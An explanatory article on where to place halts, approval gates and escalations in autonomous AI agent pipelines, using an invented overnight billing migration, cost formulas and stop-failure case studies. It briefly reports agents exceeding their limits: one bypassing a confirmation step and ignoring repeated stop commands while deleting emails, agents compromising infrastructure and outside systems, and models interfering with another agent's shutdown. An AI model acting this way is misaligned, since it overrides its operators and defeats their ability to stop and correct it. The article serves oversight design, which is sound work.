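# Human stop controls and escalation points in autonomous AI pipelines: where to place them and what they cost

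## What are halts, gates and escalations, and where do they sit in an AI pipeline?

Human stop controls let a person interrupt, approve or take over work that an AI system carries out on its own. The main ones are the halt, the approval gate and the escalation. They matter most for agents, which are AI models with tools that let them run code, send messages and change records as well as answer questions. A chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent's mistake may already be in the database by the time anyone reads about it. The people responsible therefore have to decide beforehand where the work should wait for them and which events should alert them at any hour.

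### A billing update, overnight

Take an invented company that sells subscriptions to 40,000 customers. Its billing software charges by the calendar month, and the company wants it to charge by the day, so that somebody who joins on the 20th doesn't pay for the whole month. At six in the evening the engineer in charge hands the request to a set of agents and goes home. The agents work through five phases:

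1. **Plan.** Read the existing software and write down what has to change.
2. **Write code.** Make the changes in a separate copy.
3. **Test.** Run the new code on made-up customers.
4. **Migrate customer data.** Rewrite all 40,000 real customer records in the format that the new code needs.
5. **Release.** Switch the live system to the new code, which then starts charging cards.

A sequence like this, from request to result, is a pipeline. A phase boundary is the point where one phase has ended and its output is about to become the input of the next, so the billing pipeline has four. The engineer is the operator, meaning the person or team responsible for a running pipeline, with authority to stop it. (The EU AI Act uses the word more broadly.)

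An approval gate is a point where the pipeline waits until a person approves, changes or rejects the next step. The company might put one between testing and migration, and every run would then stop there, even when nothing is wrong. An escalation passes a decision from the agent, or from monitoring software, to a person when a stated condition is met. "If more than 20 records fail to convert, ask the engineer" is an escalation rule, and on most nights it would not be triggered.

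A halt stops work already under way, and either the operator or an automatic rule can trigger it. Unlike a gate, it has no fixed place in the pipeline, so it can come at a bad moment. If the engineer halts the pipeline during testing, little is lost. But a halt halfway through the migration leaves 20,000 records in the new format and 20,000 in the old, and neither version of the software can bill everybody. The pipeline has stopped without reaching a safe state, meaning one where the stopped system does no further harm and people can resume or undo the work.

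OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a much larger halt. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service its training ran in, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks. Some workloads resumed sooner than others.

### Before, after, or only when called

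Organisations combine these controls in three common patterns, which differ in when the person decides.

When an action needs prior approval, the agent proposes it and waits. This is usually called "human in the loop" because the work can't continue without the person. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, treat the waiting point as a software component. They draw an application as a graph whose nodes are agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints. At a checkpoint, execution pauses for permission, clarification or other input. They build checkpoints in so that the limits on the application don't depend on any single agent's self-restraint, as they would with an instruction such as "please ask before touching customer data".

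With review after an action, a person checks the results once the agents have finished. In the morning, the engineer reads the new code and checks a sample of invoices. This works well for anything easy to reverse, and it can improve the next night's instructions, but it can't stop the software from charging a customer's card overnight.

The remaining pattern, autonomous running with escalation on set conditions, is called "human on the loop". The agents carry on by default, and a person steps in when something looks wrong or an alert arrives. The marketing-technology newsletter chiefmartec reserves "on the loop" for a person who watches a running agent and can intervene, and uses "at the edge" for a person who gets only the exceptions. In practice the two roles overlap, since somebody supervising a dozen agents needs alerts to know which one to look at. Writing the policies and escalation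 criteria, such as the rule about 20 failed records, is work the newsletter calls "before the loop".

Even "passive" oversight, with a person on the loop, can take up a good part of someone's working day. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a project in which an agent carried out machine-learning research over about ten weeks. During active phases, people spent one to two hours a day watching for failures and unblocking the agent. The agent itself was active for only about a tenth of the ten weeks, or roughly 170 hours. The rest went on training runs and queues for computing time. If the active phases had covered every day, oversight would have taken 70 to 140 hours, a substantial fraction of the agent's active time. The true figure is probably lower, because the active phases did not cover every day.

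A single pipeline can use all three patterns. The billing company could let the agents plan, code and test with only escalation rules, require approval before the migration, and review a sample of invoices in the morning.

### How a run pauses and resumes

The software around the model operates the gate. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the "harness", which also puts the steps in order, validates outputs and manages failures. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, the developer has marked a tool that cancels customers' orders as needing approval. The model can still decide to cancel an order, but the harness records a request for approval instead of running the tool.

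For the gate before the billing migration, the steps look roughly like this:

```
migration phase:
    report = rehearse_on_a_copy()       # touches no real records
    answer = pause_and_ask(operator, report)

        # the framework saves the run's state under an ID
        # no agent is running now
        # seven hours pass; the operator answers
        # the framework loads the state and hands over the answer

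    if answer is "approve":
        check that the customer database still matches the report
        migrate_records()
    if answer is "change":
        go back to planning with the operator's notes
    if answer is "reject":
        end the run; the old billing software stays in service
```

Frameworks differ in how they pause and resume a run. OpenAI's framework returns the pending requests with a saved state, the developer's application approves or rejects them, and the same run continues from that state. This also applies when the request comes from an agent that another agent has called. In AG-UI's *Interrupts*, part of a protocol that connects agents to the applications people use, the run ends at the pause, and a new run starts with the person's responses attached. In both cases, the work waits at an unanswered gate without using model time.

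A pipeline paused at a gate may wait forever for a person to answer. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the state and then waits indefinitely, according to its developer, LangChain. If a company wants a paused billing run to give up at nine in the morning or call a second engineer, someone has to write that rule.

LangChain's documentation also covers two problems a newcomer would probably run into. One is that LangGraph restarts the whole step (a "node", in its terms) from the top instead of resuming at the line where it stopped, so everything before the pause happens twice. This is harmless in the sketch above, because rehearsing on a copy twice changes nothing. But if the step began by emailing customers about the new prices, they would get the email twice. The developer should put actions with outside effects after the pause, or make them safe to repeat.

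The other problem is that the data can change during the wait. A report written at 1 a.m. describes the customer database at that time, but by 8 a.m. some people have joined and others have cancelled. This is why there is a check after "approve". LangChain recommends rereading prices, stock levels and similar external data after a long pause, before changing anything.

Where a separate system handles approvals, LangChain recommends starting a new job if the request changes. Otherwise, the engineer's approval of one migration could be applied to a different one. If several agents pause at once, each reply must include the ID of the question it answers.

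A pipeline can also pause because an agent stops when it shouldn't. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to one of the strongest current models, warns that the model sometimes ends its turn before the work is done, for instance by offering to continue or by giving up at an ordinary timeout. The guide also has advice for agents that ask for approvals they don't need. An engineer who finds the billing pipeline stopped may therefore be looking at a gate, an escalation, or an agent that simply stopped. The logs should show which, because only the gate and the escalation are deliberate controls.

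### What a stop costs, and what a missing stop costs

Suppose the agents reach the pre-migration gate at 1 a.m., and the engineer sees the request at 8 a.m. and reviews it in ten minutes. The gate has taken ten minutes of the engineer's time but held up the pipeline for more than seven hours, so a faster review would barely shorten the delay.

A gate's position also affects how long the work waits. If the company puts a gate after the plan, and the plan is ready at seven in the evening, an hour after the engineer left, the pipeline waits all night for approval. With gates at all four boundaries, somebody would have to stay with a job that was meant to run overnight. chiefmartec similarly complains that marketing teams that review every message an agent writes turn "scarce expertise into an approval queue".

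Now suppose the pipeline has no gates, and the planning agent misreads the rules and treats customers who have paid for a year as if they paid monthly. An attentive reader could catch this at the end of planning and correct it with one sentence. Without that check, the coding agent builds what the plan specifies, and the tests pass because they come from the same plan. The migration writes a wrong renewal date into every annual customer's record, and the release starts charging these customers for months they have already paid for. By morning the company has to issue refunds, apologize and find a way to restore the old records.

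A missing stop can be so damaging because each phase treats the previous phase's output as settled. Here, the later phases did their own work correctly. But a stop isn't justified at every point, since on most nights the plan would be fine and the stop would delay the company's work for no benefit. The choice depends on how often the agents go wrong, how likely the engineer is to notice, and how hard the damage is to undo.

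### How long agents now run unattended

The billing night is invented but not far-fetched. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which agents built 11 features for his phone app in 14.6 hours, one after another. One AI session acted as manager. For each feature it approved a plan, another agent wrote the code, two AI reviewers checked the result, the coding agent fixed what they found, and the manager merged the change into the app. At every point where the billing company might have put a person, Blahunka had put a model. The model was working for only 26% of the time, or a little under four hours. Building the app, running tests and plain idling account for much of the rest. (His breakdown came from another agent, which expected about a tenth of the time to be in the wrong category.)

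The longest runs now last much longer than a night. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a demonstration in which Anthropic used Fable 5.2 to coordinate more than 1,000 agents over eight days, producing a working prototype of an operating system. Early in 2026, a single uninterrupted run of about 25 hours was still notable enough for OpenAI to write up as an experiment in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*.

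Ordinary use lags well behind the demonstrations. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how long Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, was active for each user. On June 11 the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently reached about 71 hours in an average day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock, because the measure adds up agents working in parallel. Users outside the company ran agents for far less time. OpenAI says that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June.

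These figures don't quite measure how long agents work without a person, since somebody may correct an agent while it runs for hours. Among tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, more than half of those OpenAI's agents completed successfully over roughly the first half of 2026 had needed at least one human intervention. A company planning an overnight job like the billing update should probably expect its agents to need human help before morning, whether or not it has put in a gate.

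## What must happen for a stop command to work?

A stop command depends on several steps, any of which can fail. Somebody has to notice trouble, have the authority to stop the work, and reach a control. The command has to arrive, the running programs have to end, and the agents have to lose their access to other systems. Then somebody has to cancel the work that the agents had queued or passed on, find out what they had already done, and reverse as much of it as possible.

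### A payment run at two in the morning

If nobody at the billing company catches the planning agent's mistake, the agents release the new software at 2:00 a.m., and it begins charging customers who have already paid for the year. Every five minutes it sends 500 charges to a payment processor, an outside company that collects money from customers' cards. At 2:10 a monitoring rule triggers a text to the engineer because the company doesn't normally collect this much money at night.

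A stop can fail because the alert never reaches the engineer, or because the engineer reads it and does nothing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people stop dangerous systems, describes a misread alarm and an ignored stop button. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, control-room staff attributed a series of alarms to a familiar problem with water in the pipes, but the cause was a toxic release that killed four workers. At a station near Boston in February 2026, a man was trapped on an escalator for more than twenty minutes while riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

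The person who notices a problem may also lack the authority to act. A support worker on the night shift who sees the first complaints may have no right to switch off billing. California addressed this in its oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant. Any refinery employee may now recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. In interim advice published on August 20, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends naming the people responsible for an AI agent in higher-risk work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

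A company can decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers an alert. According to an opinion piece in Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Railways had a similar default in the nineteenth century. Crews protected a stalled train by clipping small explosive charges to the rail behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, a driver whose train set one off and who then saw no further signal had to treat the absence as a danger signal.

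The billing engineer does have the authority, but can't stop anything from a phone. Getting to a laptop and logging in takes five minutes, during which another 500 charges go out. At 2:15 the engineer halts the agents, and the harness stops prompting the model for its next step. The charges continue because the new billing software is on the company's live server and now runs without the agents, so the engineer has to switch it off separately. By then it's almost 2:20, and the software has sent 2,000 charges.

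Perez lists six places where somebody can halt an agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips underneath, and the electricity supply. None of them is enough alone. If the model stops producing output, other programs may still carry out instructions it has already issued. If an agent loses one tool, its program may try again or find another route, and a program whose server goes down can restart elsewhere. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately, and warns that they may have to restrict the agent's network access and cut its link to the model as well as end its process.

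A stop command can also take time to spread. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard, included in Perez's survey of AI rules, calls for developers to document how long it takes to turn a feature off everywhere it runs.

The agents also hold credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let them into the customer database and the payment processor. The engineer has to revoke these credentials, because otherwise the agents can pick up where they left off if something restarts them. Some keys stay valid until they expire, even after somebody closes the account behind them, which is one reason to use short-lived credentials, as the NCSC recommends. Each agent should also have its own identity. If the agents log in with the engineer's account, revoking their access also locks out the engineer, who has to repair the damage.

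Stopping the agents does not cancel jobs they have already handed to other systems. One agent may have scheduled a retry of declined cards for 3:00 a.m., and another may have asked an email service to send 2,000 receipts. Somebody has to find and cancel these jobs, which is much easier if the harness has kept a list of them.

Stopping an agent doesn't cancel payment instructions it has already sent to another system, as the Gulf News piece points out, so the business has to check whether each payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Suppose 1,000 charges have gone through, 500 are waiting at the processor, and the other 500 are uncertain because the engineer cut the connection before the processor replied. The company can refund the completed charges and try to cancel the waiting ones. But if it refunds the uncertain ones straight away, it may pay money to customers it never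 charged. It has to ask the processor about each of them first, which is quick only if every charge has a unique reference.

Even a full refund won't reverse an overdraft fee that a customer's bank may have charged in the meantime. Perez therefore proposes a delay between the instruction and any irreversible effect. For example, a bank could hold a transfer before settling it, or a system could keep deleted files recoverable. He would limit this to actions harmful enough to justify the wait. If the billing company had held each charge for an hour before sending it, the engineer could have emptied the queue at 2:20 and no customer would have paid.

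Restarting is a separate decision from stopping. The people who grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 set no date for its return, and the US regulator later let each aircraft fly only after it had the required corrections. The billing company could likewise keep the new software off until somebody has accounted for all 2,000 charges and corrected the plan. Before an incident, it should decide who can approve a restart, because at 2:30 a.m. there will be pressure to get billing running again.

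### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. They differ in whether the machine slows down under control and whether it keeps its power afterwards. For an AI agent, "power" would mean the computing it runs on, its connection to the model and its credentials.

| Category | On a machine | On the billing pipeline | What it leaves during the migration |
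|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove power immediately | End every process and revoke every credential at once | Customer records in two formats, possibly a half-written batch, and perhaps no note of where the work stopped |
| 1 | Stop under control, then remove power | Finish or undo the current batch, record the position, then end processes and revoke credentials | Records in two formats, unless the procedure also restores the old ones, but with whole batches and a known position |
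| 2 | Stop under control and keep power on | Finish the current batch, then pause with programs and credentials still live | Records in two formats, agents that can resume at any moment, and possibly a locked database |

Cutting power at once is fine while the agents are planning, writing code or testing, because they're working on a separate copy and the company loses at most a few hours of work. It's riskier during the migration. Many databases can undo a half-written batch of changes after an interruption, but they won't restore the 20,000 records that earlier batches have already converted. An abrupt shutdown is more dangerous in a process plant, where it can release heat and pressure that the running process was controlling.

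So a controlled stop followed by removal of power is probably the best default for the migration. To reach a safe state, the company would need a backup of the old records and a tested program for restoring them. The EU AI Act also requires that high-risk systems halt in a safe state. The restore program should be ordinary software, so that the clean-up doesn't depend on the agent the engineer is trying to stop. The controlled stop also needs a deadline, so that the power goes off even if the current batch hasn't finished within, say, a minute.

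Keeping the power on makes sense when the engineer only wants to check something and expects to continue in ten minutes. It's a poor choice when the agent itself may be the problem, because it still has everything it needs to keep running. The machine standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

A stop can also fail later if it depends on something staying switched on. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night firefighters put out a fire in the locomotive and shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air leaked out of the brakes, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. A paused migration could fail similarly if a lock on the customer database is all that holds it and a routine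 overnight server restart releases the lock and starts the job again.

### How much to stop

The engineer also must choose how much of the company's automation to stop. Nomotic's *Interrupt Authority*, the documentation for a tool that controls agents, describes options to stop a single action, everything one agent is doing, or a whole workflow. The tool keeps a live reference to each running action so it can interrupt the action partway through. A company with several pipelines would want a fourth option that stops all its agents.

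Stopping one action would cancel the batch of charges now going out. This is the least disruptive stop, and it's enough if only that batch is wrong. But the release agent may treat the cancelled batch as a failed attempt and send it again. Stopping the release agent prevents that, but another agent could still email receipts for charges that should never have happened. At 2:15 the engineer would probably want to stop the whole workflow, including any helpers the agents have started. That only works if the harness has recorded which helpers and scheduled jobs belong to the workflow.

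Stopping all agents is meant for cases where nobody yet knows how far a problem extends. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did something similar after its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems on July 28. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that, in one run, the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI then stopped all related evaluations, although it had traced the problem to that single run. At the billing company, stopping every agent would also shut down the ones answering customers' questions on a morning when many customers have them.

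If a system's owner can't stop part of it, they have to stop all of it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and access didn't return worldwide until July 1. A company can avoid a smaller version of this problem by dividing its agents into groups beforehand. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises listing all agents, splitting them into local groups and giving each workload an identity whose access staff can revoke.

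A command to stop "all agents" can stop only the agents its sender controls. The billing company can stop every agent it runs, and the model's provider can stop serving the model to all its customers. Bills before the US Congress would require the biggest developers to be able to do the latter. But neither the company nor the provider can stop a copy of a model that somebody else runs on their own machines.

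### Why typing "stop" is weaker than a switch

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, her own agent, which ran on software called OpenClaw, began deleting her emails in bulk. *Rogue AI is already here*, a Fortune commentary, reports that it continued despite her repeated commands to stop (Krueger, 2026). According to a post in the Open Legal Blog Archive, the agent bypassed a confirmation step Yue had set up, and she typed "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent had deleted hundreds of emails by the time she reached her desktop computer and ended the process by hand.

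Yue had noticed the problem and clearly had authority over her own inbox. But the control she could reach first went through the agent, and the one that worked was on another machine.

A typed stop command is weak partly because the agent may not read it until the current step ends, and that step could be a program that deletes 500 messages. When the model does read the command, it has to weigh that text against the rest of the conversation, including the original task. Earlier instructions can also disappear during a long task, when the harness condenses old text to fit what the model can take in at once. The NCSC warns that important constraints may be lost this way, and suggests repeating critical instructions and combining prompts with technical controls. Financial Express reports controlled experiments in which models sometimes interfered with another agent's shutdown, and telling them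 not to made this less common but did not end it.

Agents can also be too willing to stop. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. A stop command sent as text therefore needs proof of who sent it, and something other than the agent should check that proof.

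A control outside the agent avoids most of these problems because it acts on the harness, the ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. An operator can end the harness's process, close its account or cut its connection, whatever the model writes next. This works only if the agent can't access the control. If the billing agents have administrator rights on the server where the halt program runs, they could switch it off by accident while cleaning up the server. It is unclear whether an outside control would stop much more capable systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop an AI designed to evade them.

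A typed "stop" can still help, because the agent may be able to report a helper or half-finished file that appears in no log. Asking it to wrap up can save an hour of searching. The operator can give it a minute to do so, then cut its access whatever it replies.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez tried to measure this with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his coding rules and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the other 1,400. After removing 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, he had 1,213 left.

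The models recorded what had stopped each system, if anything. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete didn't count. When a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall, for example, the models recorded "no stop", even though the mall took its robots off patrol within days. By this definition, nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents, or about 80%. In the remaining 241, the stop usually came from an institution, when a company withdrew its product, an agency or court gave an order, or a platform cut off access. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32.

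The coders also judged whether a stop had been available, meaning that some actor could have activated it with a switch or a legal power. In 340 of the 972 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but missing, usually for lack of legal or institutional authority (506 incidents) and otherwise for lack of technology (126). In the October version of the paper, only these 632 incidents fit the description "no usable stop", which Financial Express applied to the whole 80% when reporting on an earlier version.

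That result depends heavily on the database's many deepfakes and similar cases, which a coding rule counted as legal gaps. But among agentic systems, which act over several steps with little supervision, the gap was technical in 30 of the 35 cases that lacked a stop. These cases seem more relevant to the billing company, which doesn't need anyone's permission to halt its own agents. However, 23 of the 30 were vehicles and robots and only six were software agents, so the study provides little evidence about pipelines.

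The classifications are also uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed 80% of the time on what stopped the system, but only 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases where they had agreed, and changed five. The database probably makes stops look rarer than they are, because a halt that prevents all harm is less likely to be reported. I think the 340 unused stops are the most useful figure for an operator, if only as a reminder that having a stop control doesn't ensure that anyone will use it.

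### Practising the halt

An organisation can find where a stop command fails by stopping its agents on purpose. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer access systems and have stopped all activity. It argues that agents should get no system access until they have passed the drill.

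The billing company could run its drill on a copy of the customer database, with a test account at the payment processor. Someone who doesn't know when the drill will happen gets the alert and halts the migration halfway through. The company then checks whether the agents' old credentials still work, looks for programs that are still running, and waits to see whether a scheduled job starts. It also compares the processor's list of charges with its own. The most useful measurement is probably the time between the alert and the agents' last action, because the company can use it to work out how many charges would have gone out in a real emergency.

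The drill should include all the agents working together, because an agent that stops properly when tested alone may have handed work to another agent. The proposal's example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents meant to work separately during a cybersecurity test coordinated with one another and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run autonomous agents during office hours at first, when more people are around to watch, and extend the work to nights and weekends once the controls have proved reliable. The billing company began with nights and weekends instead.

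Drills also test the people involved, who may need practice as much as the software needs testing. After the escalator death near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second person, and this time somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The button had been there both times, but one comparison can't prove that the campaign made the difference.

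## At which points in a pipeline should a person decide?

A person can halt a run at any moment, but someone has to decide before it starts where to put an approval gate. Few people who automate work with language models seem to include one. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of workflows built with the automation tool n8n, found a person between the model's output and an outside action in only 2.78% of them. In 68%, the output led to the action directly or through fixed logic. Many of these workflows probably don't need a person's approval, but the billing pipeline almost certainly does, because it rewrites customer records and charges cards.

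The pipeline has four phase boundaries, and each can have a gate or not. That gives 16 possible layouts, not counting gates inside a phase.

### What makes a good place for a gate

The usual first candidate is the moment before a step that is hard to undo. Many software actions look reversible but aren't, so a strict definition helps. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state was recorded in full, whoever wants to undo the action can write that state back without needing another person, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

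A converted customer record meets all three conditions if the company has a backup, the engineer can restore it, and the new software hasn't yet used the record. Once the software has used the record to send a customer a wrong invoice, the last condition can no longer be met.

Restoring a backup can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased whatever a colleague had written since. Deleting a table that an agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also destroyed a row someone else had added in the meantime. If the billing engineer restores the 1 a.m. backup at 8 a.m., everyone who subscribed in between disappears from the records.

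People also disagree about what counts as reversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 agent tools with an AI's help, their ratings matched their own draft for only 75. They rated nearly all the others harder to undo than they had in the draft. A company that sorts its agents' actions by reversibility should expect some disagreement, and should probably treat the disputed actions as irreversible.

A gate also makes sense where the work leaves the environment the company controls. Once the billing agents act outside their separate copy, fixing a mistake depends on a payment processor, a bank or 40,000 customers. *Where to Put the Human*, a blog post by Pan, gives the example of a refund agent that looks up the customer, checks the order, calculates the amount, pays the refund, sends an email and updates the customer's file. Pan would put one gate immediately before the payment and let everything else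 run, because a person reviewing the email would only be approving news of a refund that had already been paid.

That works for a refund, where the later steps follow from the payment. But the billing pipeline has two separate consequential steps. Somebody who approves the migration has agreed to a new record format but hasn't yet looked at what the new software will charge.

The gate must also cover every route to the action. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that companies often handle approvals in a system separate from the one that runs the workflow, so the approval system can't require an approval on every path. If the testing agent has a password for the live customer database, a gate before the migration phase won't stop it from changing records there. It is safer to issue that password only after the engineer approves.

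A gate also makes sense where later phases would multiply an error, as they did with the misread billing plan. Small errors also add up over a long run. Emadi (2026) notes in *The Critical Horizon* that a process of 100 steps, each 99% reliable, gets every step right only about 37% of the time.

Finally, a person has to be able to judge the material at that point. The billing plan is a couple of pages of English, and an engineer who knows the business may well notice that it treats annual customers as monthly ones. Halfway through coding, the same engineer would see unfinished files and couldn't easily tell a mistake from something the agent hadn't got to yet. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the proposed action. They also need the agent's reasoning, the data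 it used and the possible consequences. Before the migration, reviewers could get the rehearsal report and 20 customer records shown before and after conversion.

### When a gate is worth its cost

These considerations can pull in different directions. The plan is easy to judge but harmless in itself, while the migration is dangerous but hard to check. A simple rule puts them on one scale. A gate pays when

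```
p × d × L  >  c
```

where *p* is the chance that the work contains a serious error when it reaches the gate, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it there rather than later, and *c* is the cost of the review and the delay. The billing company can measure *L* and *c* in hours of an engineer's time. All the inputs below are invented.

| Gate | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Pays if p is above |
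|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the plan | 0.10 | 0.6 | 8 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Halfway through coding | 0.02 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.012 | 0.25 | 42% |
| Before the migration | 0.03 | 0.5 | 200 | 3 | 1 | 1% |

On these numbers the company should have a gate after the plan and another before the migration, and should leave the coding agent alone.

The true inputs are unknown, but no reasonable correction to them would justify the mid-coding gate, which saves only about a twentieth of the time it takes. The result for the plan gate is more sensitive to the inputs. If better agents cut the rate of seriously wrong plans from 10% to 5%, the gate would save 0.24 hours, slightly less than the time it takes.

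The migration gate saves three times as many hours as it takes, but this depends on the reviewer and on how much damage a bad migration would do. If the engineer caught only 15% of bad migrations, the gate would take 1 hour and save 0.9. If a tested restore program cut the loss from 200 hours to 20, the gate would save only 0.3 hours, and the company would do better to drop it and rely on the restore program.

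Timing can matter more than any of this. Suppose the company would give up seven minutes of an engineer's time to have the finished work an hour sooner. The migration gate, with its ten-minute review and seven-hour wait, then takes the equivalent of about an hour of engineer time. The plan gate takes 15 minutes, but only if the engineer is still at the desk. If the plan arrives at seven in the evening and waits until eight the next morning, the total rises to about 1.8 hours, which is more than the gate saves. The company could fix this by starting the agents at four instead of six.

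The same reasoning applies to a gate before the release, where the engineer would look at a few sample invoices before the software charges anyone. If one release in 50 is wrong, the engineer would catch half of those, and each catch would save 60 hours, the gate saves an average of 0.6 hours per release. That justifies spending 15 minutes on the invoices when the engineer has just approved the migration and is still there. If the release is ready at two in the morning and waits six hours, the gate loses nearly an hour, which is more than it saves.

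The rule doesn't include the time lost when a reviewer rejects good work. If the engineer sends back one good plan in ten and each needless revision takes an hour, the plan gate takes 0.09 hours more, but it still saves more time than it takes. At three good plans in ten, it no longer does. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) accounts for this problem in a test of AI supervisors. It deducts five points for every interruption and replays the run to see whether the supervisor's correction helped or did harm.

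A check can remove only the errors that are already there. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) works this out for a chain of automated steps. In its model, a more thorough check is worth buying when

```
extra cost  ≤  λ × (1 − g) × μ × (extra share of errors caught)
```

Here *μ* is the chance that the work arriving at a step is already wrong, *g* is the chance that the step would go wrong on its own, and *λ* is the loss from wrong output. The factor (1 − *g*) appears because correcting the input doesn't help if the step then goes wrong. If *λ* is 200 hours, *μ* is 3% and *g* is 1% for the migration, a second reviewer who raised the share of errors caught from 50% to 80% would be worth up to about 1.8 hours. But if most failures came from the migration program crashing halfway through, even a perfect review beforehand would prevent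 few of them.

The value of each gate also depends on the others. The estimate of 8 hours lost to a bad plan is based on a later check, such as the tests or the migration gate, stopping the plan before it reaches customers. If one bad plan in ten did reach customers and caused a loss of 200 hours, the average loss would be about 27 hours, and the plan gate would be worth 1.6 hours instead of 0.48. A company that removes one gate should therefore recalculate the value of the others.

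An average can also be the wrong guide when a loss would be ruinous. The rule treats a 1% chance of losing 20,000 hours as equal to a certain loss of 200. A small company that wouldn't survive losing 20,000 hours might reasonably add a gate even if it uses more hours on average than it saves.

### What factories know about inspection

Factories have faced the same choice for much longer. A part passes through a series of workstations, each of which may spoil it, and the factory has to decide which stations should be followed by an inspection. *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems* (Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono, 2011) reviews about fifty years of research on the question. Most of the studies look for the layout with the lowest total cost, which can include inspection, rework and scrap inside the factory, and repairs, replacements and penalties after a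 bad product reaches a customer. For the billing company, rewriting the plan counts as rework, and refunds count as costs after delivery.

The last column of the table above resembles a rule from the American quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), a factory should inspect every piece if the share of defective pieces is higher than the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Otherwise, it should inspect none. Deming's version has no *d* because it assumes that inspectors miss nothing.

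It also assumes, according to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, that the factory tests the final product anyway, that a defective part always makes that product fail, and that replacement parts are available. None of these assumptions quite holds for a billing plan, since some bad plans do no harm and others pass every test.

A company also has less reason to inspect everything or nothing when it can tell risky work from ordinary work. A gate is more useful on a night when the plan changes the rules for annual customers than on a night when it corrects a spelling mistake on the invoice. To classify requests, AWS recommends combining fixed facts, such as what the action is and what it would change, with signs from the particular request, such as an odd hour or a recent anomaly. It recommends that ordinary rules make the final classification. A model that has read the same untrusted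 text as the agent could be misled in the same way and mark a dangerous request as safe.

*When to Inspect!* (Tang and Tang, 1996) gives five rules of thumb for factories that carry over well to AI pipelines. Factories should inspect after procedures that often produce defects, and before procedures that are expensive, that a bad item could jam, that would hide a defect, or that make rework costly. The rule about hidden defects is the least obvious. The billing company's tests can hide a defect in this way, because a misread plan still passes them. An engineer who checks the plan before seeing the test results is more likely to notice the mistake than one who sees the results first.

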